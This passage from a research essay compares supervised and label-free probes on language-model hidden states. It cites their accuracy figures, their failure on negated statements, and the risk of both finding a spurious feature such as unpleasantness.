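Labels keep a probe from learning irrelevant features. In the test with random words, the supervised probe of Laurito and colleagues scored 94% where CCS scored 53%, because "Banana" and "Shed" didn't help it predict the labels. But the probe learns whatever does predict the labels, whether or not the model computed a verdict. Farquhar and colleagues add that nobody has a well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows.

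Labels don't guarantee that a probe will work on new kinds of sentences either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained supervised probes on true and false statements, and the probes scored 81 to 83% on scientific facts they hadn't seen. On negated versions of such facts, the same approach scored 37 to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score on negated facts to only 53 to 60%. The probes had learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not in slightly different sentences.

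Unlike a supervised probe, a method without labels can fail by finding a feature that nobody chose, such as an animal, a negation or a character's opinion. Researchers can't detect this from the method's loss. They usually notice only because the method disagrees with human labels, and on moral questions that disagreement may not be an error.

Finding the same direction with and without labels would be better evidence than either result alone. But both methods could still have found unpleasantness, if it is prominent in the hidden states and also predicts the labels. The agreement would be stronger evidence if it persisted in the distractor test and on the matched scenarios.
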